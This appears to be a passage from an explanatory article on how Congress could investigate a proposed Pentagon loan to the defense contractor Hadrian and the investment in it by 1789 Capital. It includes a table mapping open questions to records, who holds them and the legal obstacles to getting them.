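The order also relies on a 1949 law that lets presidents set rules to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. Several courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors because they thought it stretched that law too far. A rule about answering Congress seems even less related to efficient purchasing. A contractor could challenge the order on that ground, but few companies will want to sue their biggest customer. The order may first be tested when a committee takes a contractor to court.

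Federal law bars defense contractors from punishing employees who give members of Congress evidence of serious waste or lawbreaking on a Pentagon contract. This gives Hadrian's employees some protection, but it may not cover disclosures about a loan that is still under discussion.

### Which records could settle which questions?

| Open question | Record that could settle it | Who has it | Main obstacle |
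|---|---|---|---|
| How much of Hadrian does 1789 Capital own? | Hadrian's list of shareholders | Hadrian | Business confidentiality |
| How much could Trump Jr. earn? | The fund's agreement on dividing profits | 1789 Capital | Confidentiality; possible claims based on the Mazars case |
| Did 1789 Capital know about federal money before it invested? | Hadrian's briefings to investors; 1789 Capital's investment memos | Both companies | Breadth of the request |
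| Is the loan $15 billion, and who would borrow it? | The application and draft terms | Hadrian and OSC | The executive order |
| Who proposed the loan, and when? | Hadrian's first proposal and OSC's replies | Hadrian and OSC | The executive order |
| Did senior officials overrule the staff? | OSC's credit analysis and its successive drafts | Pentagon | Executive privilege |
| Why did the Navy choose Hadrian? | The Navy's selection documents | Navy | Executive privilege; trade secrets |
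| Did the White House or Trump Jr. ask for help? | Emails, calendars, call logs and encrypted messages | White House, Pentagon and Trump Jr. | Executive privilege; deleted messages |

A committee that wanted quick results would start with Hadrian's list of shareholders. Hadrian could produce it in an afternoon, and it contains no advice to the president. The list would replace the current rough estimate of 1789 Capital's stake with an exact figure.

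Investigators would need the records at the bottom of the table to answer the question of influence. Some may not exist, since a request made by phone might leave only a line in a call log. Investigators would then have to question the people involved under oath. Congress has previously subpoenaed Trump Jr. In May 2019 the Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, did so over Russian contacts during the 2016 campaign. He agreed to a limited interview and testified in private about five weeks later.
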